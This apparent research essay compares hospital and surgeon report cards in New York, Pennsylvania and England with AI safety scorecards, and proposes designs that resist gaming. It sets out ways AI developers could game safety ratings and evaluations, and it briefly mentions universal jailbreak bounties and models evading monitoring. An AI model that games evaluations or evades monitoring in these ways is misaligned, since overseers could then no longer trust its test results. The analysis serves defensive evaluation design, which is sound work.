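New York State has published death rates after heart surgery since 1990. A death is much harder to leave out of the records than a fall in a nursing home, but surgeons can still influence their death rates by choosing whom to operate on. In England, the government published star ratings from 2001 to 2005. These depended heavily on waiting times, which some hospitals and ambulance services falsified. Both schemes probably improved care for many patients.

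### How New York and Pennsylvania rated surgeons

The American report cards cover coronary artery bypass surgery, which uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, trace New York's scheme to data that showed large differences in surgical results across the state. According to *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume*, the newspaper Newsday sued the state for the figures on individual hospitals and surgeons, and after a settlement New York passed a law defining what it would disclose. The state released death rates for hospitals in December 1990 and for surgeons from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992.

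A raw death rate would make the surgeons who take the hardest cases look the worst, so both states adjust for how ill the patients were. Statisticians estimate each patient's chance of dying from age, other illnesses and similar facts, and add up these chances to get an expected number of deaths. In simplified form,

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average.

Suppose 6 of a surgeon's 200 patients die, the expected number of deaths is also 6, and the state average death rate is 3%. The surgeon's adjusted rate is then 3%. If the hospital records more of the same patients' illnesses, the expected number might rise to 8, which would lower the adjusted rate to 2.25% even though the same patients died.

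Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found signs of gaming in New York. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition, rose from about 7% to about 17%. Other recorded risk factors also rose sharply. Green and Wintfeld estimated that these increases accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in the state's adjusted death rate.

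Some of the extra diagnoses were probably genuine, because hospitals that had never recorded lung disease now had a reason to. The later adjustment may therefore have been fairer than the earlier one, but comparing the two years still overstates how much surgery improved.

### Who got an operation

Surgeons would still have an incentive to avoid sick patients even if records were perfectly accurate. A surgeon who examines two people with diabetes can see that one is much frailer, even if their database entries are the same. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) adds two less obvious reasons. Mediocre surgeons get nearly the same results as excellent ones on healthy patients, so they can hide their weakness by treating more healthy patients. A surgeon who fears a run of bad luck may also avoid sick patients, because their outcomes vary more even if the risk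 adjustment is right on average.

In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among the cardiologists surveyed, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

To find out what surgeons did, Dranove and colleagues compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in states without such report cards. Using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994, they followed bypass patients, whom surgeons could choose, and 1.77 million heart attack patients, whom hospitals can hardly choose because a heart attack is an emergency. They measured how ill patients already were by how much hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. The table shows how that amount changed, adjusted for inflation, between 1990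 and 1994.

| | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed by about the same amount everywhere, so elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania had not become healthier overall. But patients having bypass surgery there were healthier than earlier bypass patients. After allowing for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated the shift at 4% to 5%.

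They then tracked the heart attack patients over the following year. The healthier group, those who had not been in hospital the year before, had more bypass operations and were slightly less likely to return to hospital with heart failure. In the sicker group, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, a large increase compared with the 9.4% average for all heart attack patients, and second heart attacks rose by about half a point. One version of the analysis also found about 0.8 points more deaths among sicker patients, but the other found no significant change. Hospitals spent more on both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

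The evidence that sicker patients did worse is stronger than the explanation for it. In the main comparison, sicker heart attack patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before. The share who had an angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, although the report cards did not cover that treatment. That drop was smaller than the rise in heart failure readmissions, so it cannot explain all of the harm. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals also delayed treatment and became more cautious with sick patients in ways the data do not show.

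Only two states adopted these report cards, so something else that changed there could have affected the results. Dranove and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, comparing the two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The harm to sicker patients remained, and this time their rate of bypass operations also fell, by about one percentage point. The increase in spending was no longer statistically significant.

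The study also found that severely ill heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough stand-in for good hospitals. This is a benefit that report cards should produce, since sick patients have the most to gain from a skilled surgeon.

### Evidence that surgery improved

A Duke University study, summarized in California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. It found that results of bypass surgery in New York had "improved markedly" and that access had not declined. The share of elderly New York bypass patients who went to other states for surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992, whereas it might have risen if surgeons had been turning away difficult cases. But this figure leaves out patients who had no operation anywhere, and the period ends in the year New York began to publish individual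 surgeons' results.

When Dranove and colleagues looked only at the people in their own data who had bypass surgery, they saw deaths within a year fall by about one percentage point in the report-card states, much like the improvement the Duke team had found. The studies disagreed mainly because they counted different patients.

An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. A surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, each with a 1% risk of dying, and 20 sicker ones, each with a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon replaces ten of the sicker patients with healthier ones, the average falls to 1.9 without any improvement in surgery. The ten patients turned away might each face a 20% risk without an operation, so on average two would die instead of one, and neither death would count against the surgeon. Risk adjustment corrects for this only if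 the database records what made those ten patients sicker.

Selection does not rule out real improvement, however, and the 2003 study covers at most the first four years of the report cards. Jha and Epstein studied a longer period in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (2006). Patients who picked a top-rated hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. The ratings were therefore useful, though some of the gap could reflect differences between patients that the adjustment missed. Few patients seem to have acted on the ratings, because good results did not increase market share.

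Surgeons whose patients had the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Jha and Epstein, who had data from 1989 to 2002, tried to contact all the surgeons who had disappeared from the reports, according to MDedge. If the departing surgeons were less skilled, patients gained from their leaving. But a few may have been unlucky or treated unusually frail patients.

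If ratings barely affect how many patients a surgeon gets, money is unlikely to be the main reason surgeons respond to them. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, separated Pennsylvania surgeons' response to the prospect of winning or losing patients from their response to learning how they compared with their colleagues. The second response, which he attributes to surgeons' desire to do good work, improved quality four times as much as the first.

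Kolstad's result is encouraging for AI scorecards, because AI developers, like surgeons, have little income at stake in their grades. But until the state publishes the figures, a surgeon may not know that colleagues have lower patient death rates. An AI developer learns less from its scorecard, which mostly repeats what the developer has already published, although the comparison with rivals may be new.

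Publication may also get credit for changes it did not cause. New York's data prompted quality improvement work inside hospitals, and a state could encourage such work without naming anyone. Shahian, Normand and colleagues (2001), in *Cardiac surgery report cards*, contrast public ratings with confidential programs in which surgeons learn from one another's results. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* lists a study in which deaths fell no faster in Cleveland, where a separate scheme published hospitals' results, than in the rest of the state.

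More than two decades after the Dranove study, Leivaditis and colleagues still find modest improvements in some results and a reluctance to take high-risk patients. New York's report cards probably helped many surgical patients, but in the early years they probably also harmed some people who did not have surgery.

### Managers' jobs and eight minutes

English managers had more to lose from a bad rating than American surgeons did. From 2001 the government gave each local health organisation, or trust, zero to three stars a year based on about 50 measures, with a few key targets counting most. By the mid-2000s the ratings covered about 600 trusts, including those that ran hospitals and ambulance services. Managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal, while successful trusts could earn more freedom from inspection. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*,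 call this system "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients in emergency departments stayed longer than the four-hour target, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The target became a key part of their star rating in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%. The target had not changed, so the new consequences of missing it probably caused the jump.

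Some of the jump was false. A government inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of calls declines fairly smoothly with each extra minute. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it, which suggests that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes to meet the limit. Crews hurrying to meet it could cause some bunching, but probably not such a sudden drop.

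A trust could also improve its figures without changing any recorded response times. Trusts classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening, and they started timing their responses at different points. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes. Rural patients would then have waited longer, even though the trust met its target with accurate times.

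Some emergency departments left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target, so those ambulances were unavailable for other calls. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured waits. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

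Patient surveys provide a check on hospitals' figures for emergency waits. In 2004–05 hospitals reported seeing 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients said they had been seen that quickly, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but they had no star rating to protect. Since their answers also improved, waits probably did get shorter, though by less than hospitals claimed.

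Nobody knows how common gaming was, because the government never audited the data systematically. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. These cases ranged from junior staff following a wrong procedure to apparently deliberate manipulation. Another public auditor checked 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood found gaming at between 7% and 33% of organisations across the studies they reviewed. They suggest gaming spreads because honest managers see others gain from cheating.

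In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood explain that when a hospital meets its targets, the public can't tell whether care is good throughout the hospital or has become worse wherever nobody measures it. The hospital may also have met a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or invented the figures.

### England compared with Scotland and Wales

Comparing England with the rest of the United Kingdom is a better test of whether the ratings worked, because the other health services did not publish star ratings or punish managers for missing targets. At the end of March 2003, almost no one in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, 10% of those on the waiting list had waited that long, as had 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waits in those three countries had not generally improved since 2000.

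England's figures include any false reporting that took place, and the countries differed in more than their ratings. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland more closely and also examined differences among English hospitals. It found that the targets had shortened waits, and it found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients were in worse health when they left. *Does 'Naming and Shaming' Work for Schools and Hospitals?* (Bevan and Wilson, 2013) compared England with Wales and also found better performance where the government published ratings and acted on them.

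The multitask model predicts more damage to unmeasured care than was found. One possible explanation is that shortening a waiting list is largely a matter of scheduling, and managers may have done much of that work rather than the doctors and nurses who determine the quality of treatment. If so, shortening waits and treating patients well did not compete strongly for the same people's time.

Some patients still suffered serious harm. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and probably more. This is consistent with Propper and colleagues' finding, since harm in one clinic can easily go unnoticed in an average across hospitals.

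The stars were also a poor guide to care they did not measure. A study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. A patient therefore could not judge intensive care from the stars, but the finding does not show that the ratings damaged that care.

### How AI developers could do the same

An AI developer could protect its record by skipping a safety test it expects to go badly, much as a surgeon can protect a death rate by turning away a frail patient. Some tests are missing, including human uplift trials, but there is no evidence that any developer skipped one because it feared the result. Developers also have less to gain from this than surgeons do, because the AI Safety Index gives lower grades for missing tests, whereas a patient who never has surgery does not appear in a surgeon's figures.

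Ambulance services had some freedom to decide which calls were life-threatening, and a developer that reports its own safety incidents could likewise define them in its own favor. For example, it might count a model breaking into another company's computers only if this caused financial loss. No developer is known to have narrowed its definition to improve a grade, so this too is only a possibility. A narrower definition would have little effect on the AI Safety Index's record of major incidents, which draws on court rulings and press reports.

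AI developers set their own danger thresholds, which gives them a way to game ratings that ambulance services did not have. The government had fixed the ambulance limit at eight minutes, so a service that took nine could appear to meet it only by changing its record. A developer that knows how capable its new model is could set a threshold just above that level and then truthfully report that the model had not crossed it. SaferAI's checklist does not cover how high a threshold is, so it would probably miss this.

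No one has documented a developer doing this. In the closest known case, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month the standard took effect, but that changed the protections a model needed rather than the capability level that required them.

### Why AI has no death rate

New York could rate surgeons by their results because some patients die after heart surgery every year. The worst outcomes that AI raters worry about, such as a pandemic started with the help of a model or a permanent loss of human control over AI, have not happened, so raters cannot use them to tell which developer is safest.

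Small numbers are a problem even in surgery. Bevan and Hood note that only about 2% of heart surgery patients die, so a single extra death can greatly change a surgeon's results for the year. A surgeon whose true death rate is 3% also has about a 5% chance of performing 100 operations in a row without losing a patient, simply by luck.

A clean record is even weaker evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose each of nine developers had an independent 1% chance of causing one every year, which most people would consider an intolerable risk. There would still be about a 76% chance of three years passing without a catastrophe. If one did happen, the information would come too late to be much use to a rater.

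Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", indicators that measure performance directly, and "tin openers", which only prompt further questions. Waiting times are close to a dial when hospitals record them honestly. For catastrophic AI risk, raters have only tin openers, such as a safety framework or the result of a dangerous-capability test. Lawsuits and reports of smaller harms are real outcomes, but a company that handles user privacy badly may or may not be careless about biological weapons.

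The lack of outcome data also makes it hard to know how much weight each indicator should get. New York's statisticians could estimate how much heart failure or old age adds to the risk of surgery because they had records of tens of thousands of operations, including which patients had died. AI raters have no such data on how much an outside audit or a whistleblowing policy lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so they have to choose the weights by judgment.

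## How rating designers can resist gaming

Raters who have no outcome data can still make their grades harder to game. Most remedies come from economics or ratings in other fields, and nobody seems to have tested them on an AI safety scorecard. Some can be done with only a spreadsheet, but others need legal powers that a small nonprofit doesn't have.

### Checking claims

Suppose a developer could gain G from a false answer in a rater's survey. Someone catches the lie with probability p, in which case the developer gains nothing and loses L. On average the lie brings in (1 − p)G − pL, so checking deters it when

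pL > (1 − p)G.

If a rater checks one claim in ten, the penalty for a false claim has to be more than nine times the developer's gain from it to deter lying. If the rater checks half the claims, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. The same arithmetic applies to broken commitments. If one breach in ten came to light and the only penalty was the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than about $111,000 to the developer.

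A rater can't fine developers, only lower their grades and explain why, so its best option is to increase the chance of catching false claims. Random checks help against a developer that lies often. If a developer makes 20 false claims and the rater has a 10% chance of investigating each one, the rater has an 88% chance of catching at least one, and it could then refuse credit for the whole domain. A single false claim would still have a 90% chance of going undetected, so the rater should always check the few claims that matter most.

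Raters can't test a statement that is too vague to be false, such as a company's assurance that it takes safety seriously, so they should give credit only for claims that someone could in principle disprove.

Medicare's use of payroll records to rate nursing home staffing is good evidence that requiring verifiable data changes the figures reported. AI raters lack Medicare's power to demand records, so they will have to rely on evidence from people with better access.

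*Auditors.* The Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of nine companies' own safety evaluations and entered "not mentioned" for all nine. Illinois will require something similar from 2028, when SB 315 will oblige large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met the law's requirements for safety frameworks. The auditor must see unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor but can't tie the payment to the result, and it must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Raters could use these reports for free, but the reports would mostly cover compliance, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

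Federal rules may arrive sooner. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also compare three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, the closest proposal to a nursing home inspection. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its original version included independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three bills was law in early December 2026.

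Researchers who test a model before release can confirm or contradict some of its developer's claims. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, are a cheap way to check claims about safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a method that would get GPT-5.5 past its safeguards on all five questions in a biology set. But participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings, so a rater could see that the program existed but not what participants had found.

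Employees often know whether a test took place and whether anyone acted on the result. A rater could ask current and former staff a few anonymous yes-or-no questions and compare their answers with the company's, much as patient surveys provided a check on English hospitals' waiting times. Even a small rating group could afford this. However, the angriest and most loyal employees are probably the most likely to reply, and members of a small safety team may be identifiable from their answers. It would therefore be better to ask the company about any contradictions than to base a score on them.

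### Scoring follow-through

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* covers whether a framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it (adherence), and whether outsiders can confirm both (assurance). For adherence, graders consider how hard the commitments are to meet, whether anyone monitors compliance, and whether the responsible staff have enough resources and protection from interference by, for example, product teams. For assurance, they consider how clearly the company explains its commitments and whether third parties review the framework and audit its use.

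The question about difficulty helps offset SaferAI's preference for "will" over "may". A company that promises security nobody can yet achieve would gain points for firm wording but lose them for feasibility. A company could also make its framework feasible by promising very little, so graders need the effectiveness criteria too.

The rubric suggests three ways to apply these criteria. Raters could survey experts, ideally more than 20. They could run a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again. Or auditors with access to confidential information and key staff could do the grading. A small group could manage a survey, and perhaps a Delphi study if it found experts with the time, but both would mostly collect opinions about the same public documents. Only an audit is likely to show whether a safety team can resist a product team. The rubric's criterion on outside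 scrutiny still rewards written commitments, because it is defined as the extent to which a framework explicitly commits to such scrutiny.

A rater that can see some practice could tie the score to it more tightly. In the earlier effort example, a developer divided 10 units between documents, D, and practice, P, and got its best score by putting everything into documents. Suppose the rater instead scores the smaller of D and P:

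| Effort on documents | Effort on practice | Original score | Smaller of D and P | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

The developer's best choice is now an even split, which raises safety from 2 to 6. The rubric has a similar suggestion in a footnote, to multiply its category scores so that a low one hurts the total. In the example, multiplying D by P also makes an even split the best choice.

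The new rule gives a score of zero to a developer that does everything safely and writes nothing down, although it's the safest of the three. The rule also can't replace verification, because its effect depends on how well the rater can see practice. Suppose the rater learns about practice partly from documents, so its measure of practice is a × P + (1 − a) × D. An even split is still the developer's best choice if a is more than one half, but if a is less than one half, the developer does best by putting everything into documents again, and safety falls back to 2.

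A less demanding version would split the credit for each promise. A company would get half for publishing the promise and half for showing that it had kept it, and the first half would expire after a year without evidence. SaferAI gave G42 90% for promising annual audits. Under this rule, G42 would have started with 45% and would have had to produce an audit to keep it. Raters would have to spend time looking for evidence, and some companies would lose points because they had good reason to keep their work secret.

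### Capping the overall grade

Medicare now limits the stars of hospitals with poor safety scores, and the Future of Life Institute could limit its overall grades in a similar way. Suppose no company's overall score could be more than one grade point above its lowest domain. This is how the rule would change the Summer 2026 results:

| Company | Lowest domain grade | Published score | Score with cap |
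|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (1.3) | 2.66 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.3) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D (1.0) | 2.01 | 2.0 |
| Meta | F (0) | 1.32 | 1.0 |

The other five companies already score below 1.0, so the cap wouldn't affect them. Anthropic would keep its C+, and Meta would drop from a D+ to a D. Existential Safety is the lowest domain in all four cases.

These figures treat each letter grade as the bottom of its range, which probably overstates the effect. Anthropic's D+ could stand for anything up to just under 1.7, and at 1.66 or more the cap wouldn't lower its score. The institute has the exact figures and could apply the rule in minutes.

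The cap would change developers' incentives more than their grades. Anthropic could currently add 0.17 to its overall score by raising Information Sharing from a B+ to an A+, but with the cap this would add nothing. Raising Existential Safety from a D+ to a C- would add 0.4 with the cap (from 2.3 to 2.7), but only 0.07 without it.

Using the Existential Safety grade to cap a company's overall grade could invite gaming, because one of the domain's four indicators is a published strategy. A company held back by the cap would have a strong reason to write an impressive one. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to earn a high grade in this domain honestly, in which case the cap would give the leading companies similar overall grades and hide real differences in their other work. Caps are safest on domains that are hard to fake, so Risk Assessment might be a better choice once outsiders can verify the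 tests.

### Indicators that developers can't predict

Some English hospitals brought in extra staff for the weeks when they knew the government would measure waiting times. Bevan and Hood proposed making the assessment less predictable so that managers couldn't aim at an exact target, and accepted that it would also be somewhat less transparent.

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyzes when secrecy about rewards helps. In its model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the worker also knows how much each task counts, he concentrates on the easier one. If he doesn't know which task will earn the higher reward, he works on both as insurance, but the employer has to compensate him for the extra risk.

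Secrecy about what will be scored works best on cautious developers, because they want to insure themselves against a low score. Suppose the rater in the effort example tosses a coin to decide whether to score D or P. A developer that cares only about its average score expects 5 points from any split of effort, so it has no reason to change, but one that wants to avoid a zero will choose an even split, which guarantees it 5.

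Truong, Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to tests of AI models in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. They prove that a fixed, published set of tests can't give a developer a reason to improve on anything outside the set. If the evaluator draws one test at random from a private set, the developer does best by preparing for every test it thinks might come up. It may even prepare for risks the evaluator doesn't know about. The result is best for society if the developer's guesses about what might come up match what matters to the public.

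Each round of testing gives some of the secret away. If the evaluator draws k tests per round from N possible ones, the limit that Truong and colleagues prove on the harm from specialisation grows after t rounds in proportion to

kt / (kt + N).

With 100 possible tests and 20 drawn each round, the limit reaches a sixth of its maximum after one round and half after five. Drawing only 10 would slow the leak but more than double the variance in scores that comes from random selection of the tests. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep finding new kinds of test, because reshuffling the old ones isn't enough.

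In their model, a developer can do well on a test only by improving at the task. This is often untrue of scorecards. A developer that expects questions on any of 100 safety practices may write a paragraph on each, and randomizing the questions would then broaden its documents without making its work safer. The method is more promising for anything a rater can observe directly, such as how a released model responds to dangerous requests.

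Changing the indicators also makes editions harder to compare, as the rewritten 2025 edition of Stanford's transparency index showed. A rater could keep a fixed core of indicators to measure trends, rotate the rest, and publish separate scores for the two parts. If companies improved only on the core, that would be a sign of gaming. The rater would also have to stop telling companies in advance which steps would raise their scores, so those that want to improve would lose useful guidance.

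In Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and colleagues recommend a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that its measures lapse unless someone shows that they still work. Their warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and test results that improve while real-world outcomes don't. A small group could run this review itself, although Gasser and colleagues want independent reviewers. On a safety scorecard, the first sign to look for might be an indicator that gives every company full marks and hasn't changed any decision that anyone can name.

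### Less weight on what is easy to manipulate

A recent disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic concerns a measure that companies could easily manipulate. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of AI capability, in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity, or pretraining loss, reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Companies could agree not to pass a certain level until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

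In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on this measure. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them. One is that a company could change its training so that the figure got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Here the company wants its model to look less capable than it is, whereas on a safety scorecard it wants to look safer.

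The measure also misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for closed models, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

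Kaplan's remaining concern, an example of Campbell's law, is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, and Pachocki had suggested using other measurements alongside perplexity. But the objection depends on how training works, and other researchers can check it. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

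How much weight should a rater give to a measure that people can manipulate? The economists Frankel and Kartik studied this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022). In a simplified version of their model, each developer's score is

score = quality + w × skill at gaming,

where w is the weight that the final rating gives to the score. If every developer were equally good at gaming, the rater could subtract the same amount from each. Developers differ, though, and the rater can't see by how much. The more the rating depends on the score, the more developers game it and the less it reveals about quality.

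Suppose quality and skill at gaming vary equally among developers and are unrelated. With full weight, w = 1, the rating is no more accurate than giving every developer the average. A statistician who adjusts the weight to fit developers' behavior will settle at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik argue that the rater should set the weight lower still, because a lower weight reduces the gaming itself. In this example the best weight is about 0.59, and the average squared error is about 9% smaller than at 0.68.

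The rater has to commit in advance to the low weight on the easy indicators. Once it had the cleaner scores, a weight of about 0.74 would fit them better, and developers who expected the rater to switch to it would go back to gaming. A rater that publishes its evidence also can't stop journalists or customers from giving the easy indicators more weight.

This is a reason for the AI Safety Index to count publications and signatures less. With even weights, they make up about 43% of the overall grade. Halving the weight of each would cut their share to about 27%. A small group could easily make this change, but it would weaken the reward for disclosures that outsiders need. Halving still seems better than dropping them, as U.S. News did with class size, at least for documents that let outsiders check something.

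### Separate grades, bad news and withdrawn promises

Gasser and colleagues object to any single score for a complex system because it hides cases where one quality improves and another gets worse. The simplest response for a safety scorecard is to publish separate grades for disclosure and practice, with no average. A company that wrote excellent documents and did little else would then get an A for disclosure and an F for practice, which is more informative than a single C. Raters already have most of the evidence they would need. Newspapers might still average the two grades or report only the more dramatic one.

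A scorecard should also make it safe to report bad news. For each test, a company should score highest for publishing a good result, lower for publishing a bad one, and lowest for publishing nothing. If publishing nothing scores as well as publishing a bad result, a company has no reason to publish the bad result. If good and bad results score the same, as they do in Stanford's index, the company gets no credit for fixing the problem. A company could still earn the credit for a bad result by reporting a trivial problem, so the rater should decide which results count before it sees them.

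Withdrawn commitments are harder to handle because a company that drops a promise usually keeps the credit it earned while the promise stood. If a pledge added 0.2 grade points in each of four editions, the rater could subtract 0.2 in each of the next four, leaving the company no better off than if it had never made the pledge. A larger penalty would make cautious companies avoid promising anything, and they already have legal reasons to be careful. The rater could waive the penalty if the company replaced the pledge with something at least as strong. The institute has already set out the old and new pause pledges side by side, which provides much of the necessary record.

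Publishing ranges of grades would discourage companies from chasing tiny gains. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which can't mean much when seven people are grading by judgment. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade each company received in each domain, without naming the reviewers, and put companies whose ranges overlap heavily in the same band. However, a company just below the edge of a band would have more to gain from a cosmetic change. English ambulance services had the same incentive when their response times were just over the eight-minute target.

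The rater's independence also matters, because a company can gain points by pleasing the rater. The Future of Life Institute could stop scoring companies on whether they answer its survey or endorse the superintelligence statement, and give credit only for useful information in the survey answers. Gasser and colleagues also recommend using several evaluators with different incentives. AI already has several raters, but they share indicators and evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent raters would be.

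### Redesigning one indicator

External testing before release is a good indicator for trying these ideas because the outside testers can say what happened. The Future of Life Institute currently asks each company who tested its model, what access and financial terms the testers had, and how free they were to publish. Reviewers then consider the answers when they grade the company on Risk Assessment.

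The redesigned version has four parts, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points:

| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | after release, or unknown | before public release | before broad use inside the company |
| Access | public version only, or unknown | version from before release | version without training to refuse dangerous requests |
| Publication | company's summary only, or unknown | testers' own report after company review | testers' own report without company approval |
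| Ties | unknown, or pay depends on results | paid, whatever the results | at least one tester with no financial or governance ties |

A company's overall score is the lowest of its four part scores, and the rater publishes all four. The testers' findings don't affect the score, so a company loses no points if they find a serious problem. The rater emails the testers to confirm each answer, and if a confidentiality agreement prevents them from replying, the company gets 0 for publication. The rater picks the model to examine at random from those the company has released since the last edition.

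Without the emails or the lottery, the evidence in the institute's 2026 grading sheet gives roughly these results:

| Company | Timing | Access | Publication | Ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The other five companies also get 0. Meta names eight outside firms, more than any other company, but doesn't say whether they could publish or what ties they had to Meta, so naming more wouldn't raise its score. Google DeepMind has the final say over what appears about its testers' findings. Anthropic's zero is probably too harsh. Its only named tester is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that OpenAI lists as having no financial or governance ties to OpenAI, so a single email might raise Anthropic's score to 1.

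A developer determined to raise its score without better testing would still have several options.

A company could hire a friendly tester for an easy job, such as checking whether the model refuses rude requests, and allow full access and free publication. If the tester did the job before release and the pay didn't depend on the results, the company would earn 1 point, as much as OpenAI gets, because the indicator doesn't cover what the testers examined. The rater could require tests for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. It should set that list itself, since a company that chose it could shorten it.

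A developer could give testers an early version of a model and then change it. After release, the rater could ask the testers to repeat a few of their tests on the public version, which would at least catch large changes.

A developer could call a launch to 40% of its staff "limited". A percentage would leave less room for interpretation, so the rater could ask what share of employees had access on the day the tests ended, and put the same question to some employees. If the rater set the limit at 10%, it should expect many companies to report figures just below it, such as 9%.

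The most difficult case involves no false statements. Testers who want to be invited back may soften their reports, even when nobody has asked them to and they're free to publish whatever they like. The rater could give full credit only when testers have published a report, but a bland report would qualify. It would be better if someone other than the developer chose the testers, perhaps by lot from a qualified pool, so that they wouldn't lose future work by writing a critical report. A small outside group could put together such a pool, but it couldn't force a developer to give the testers access.
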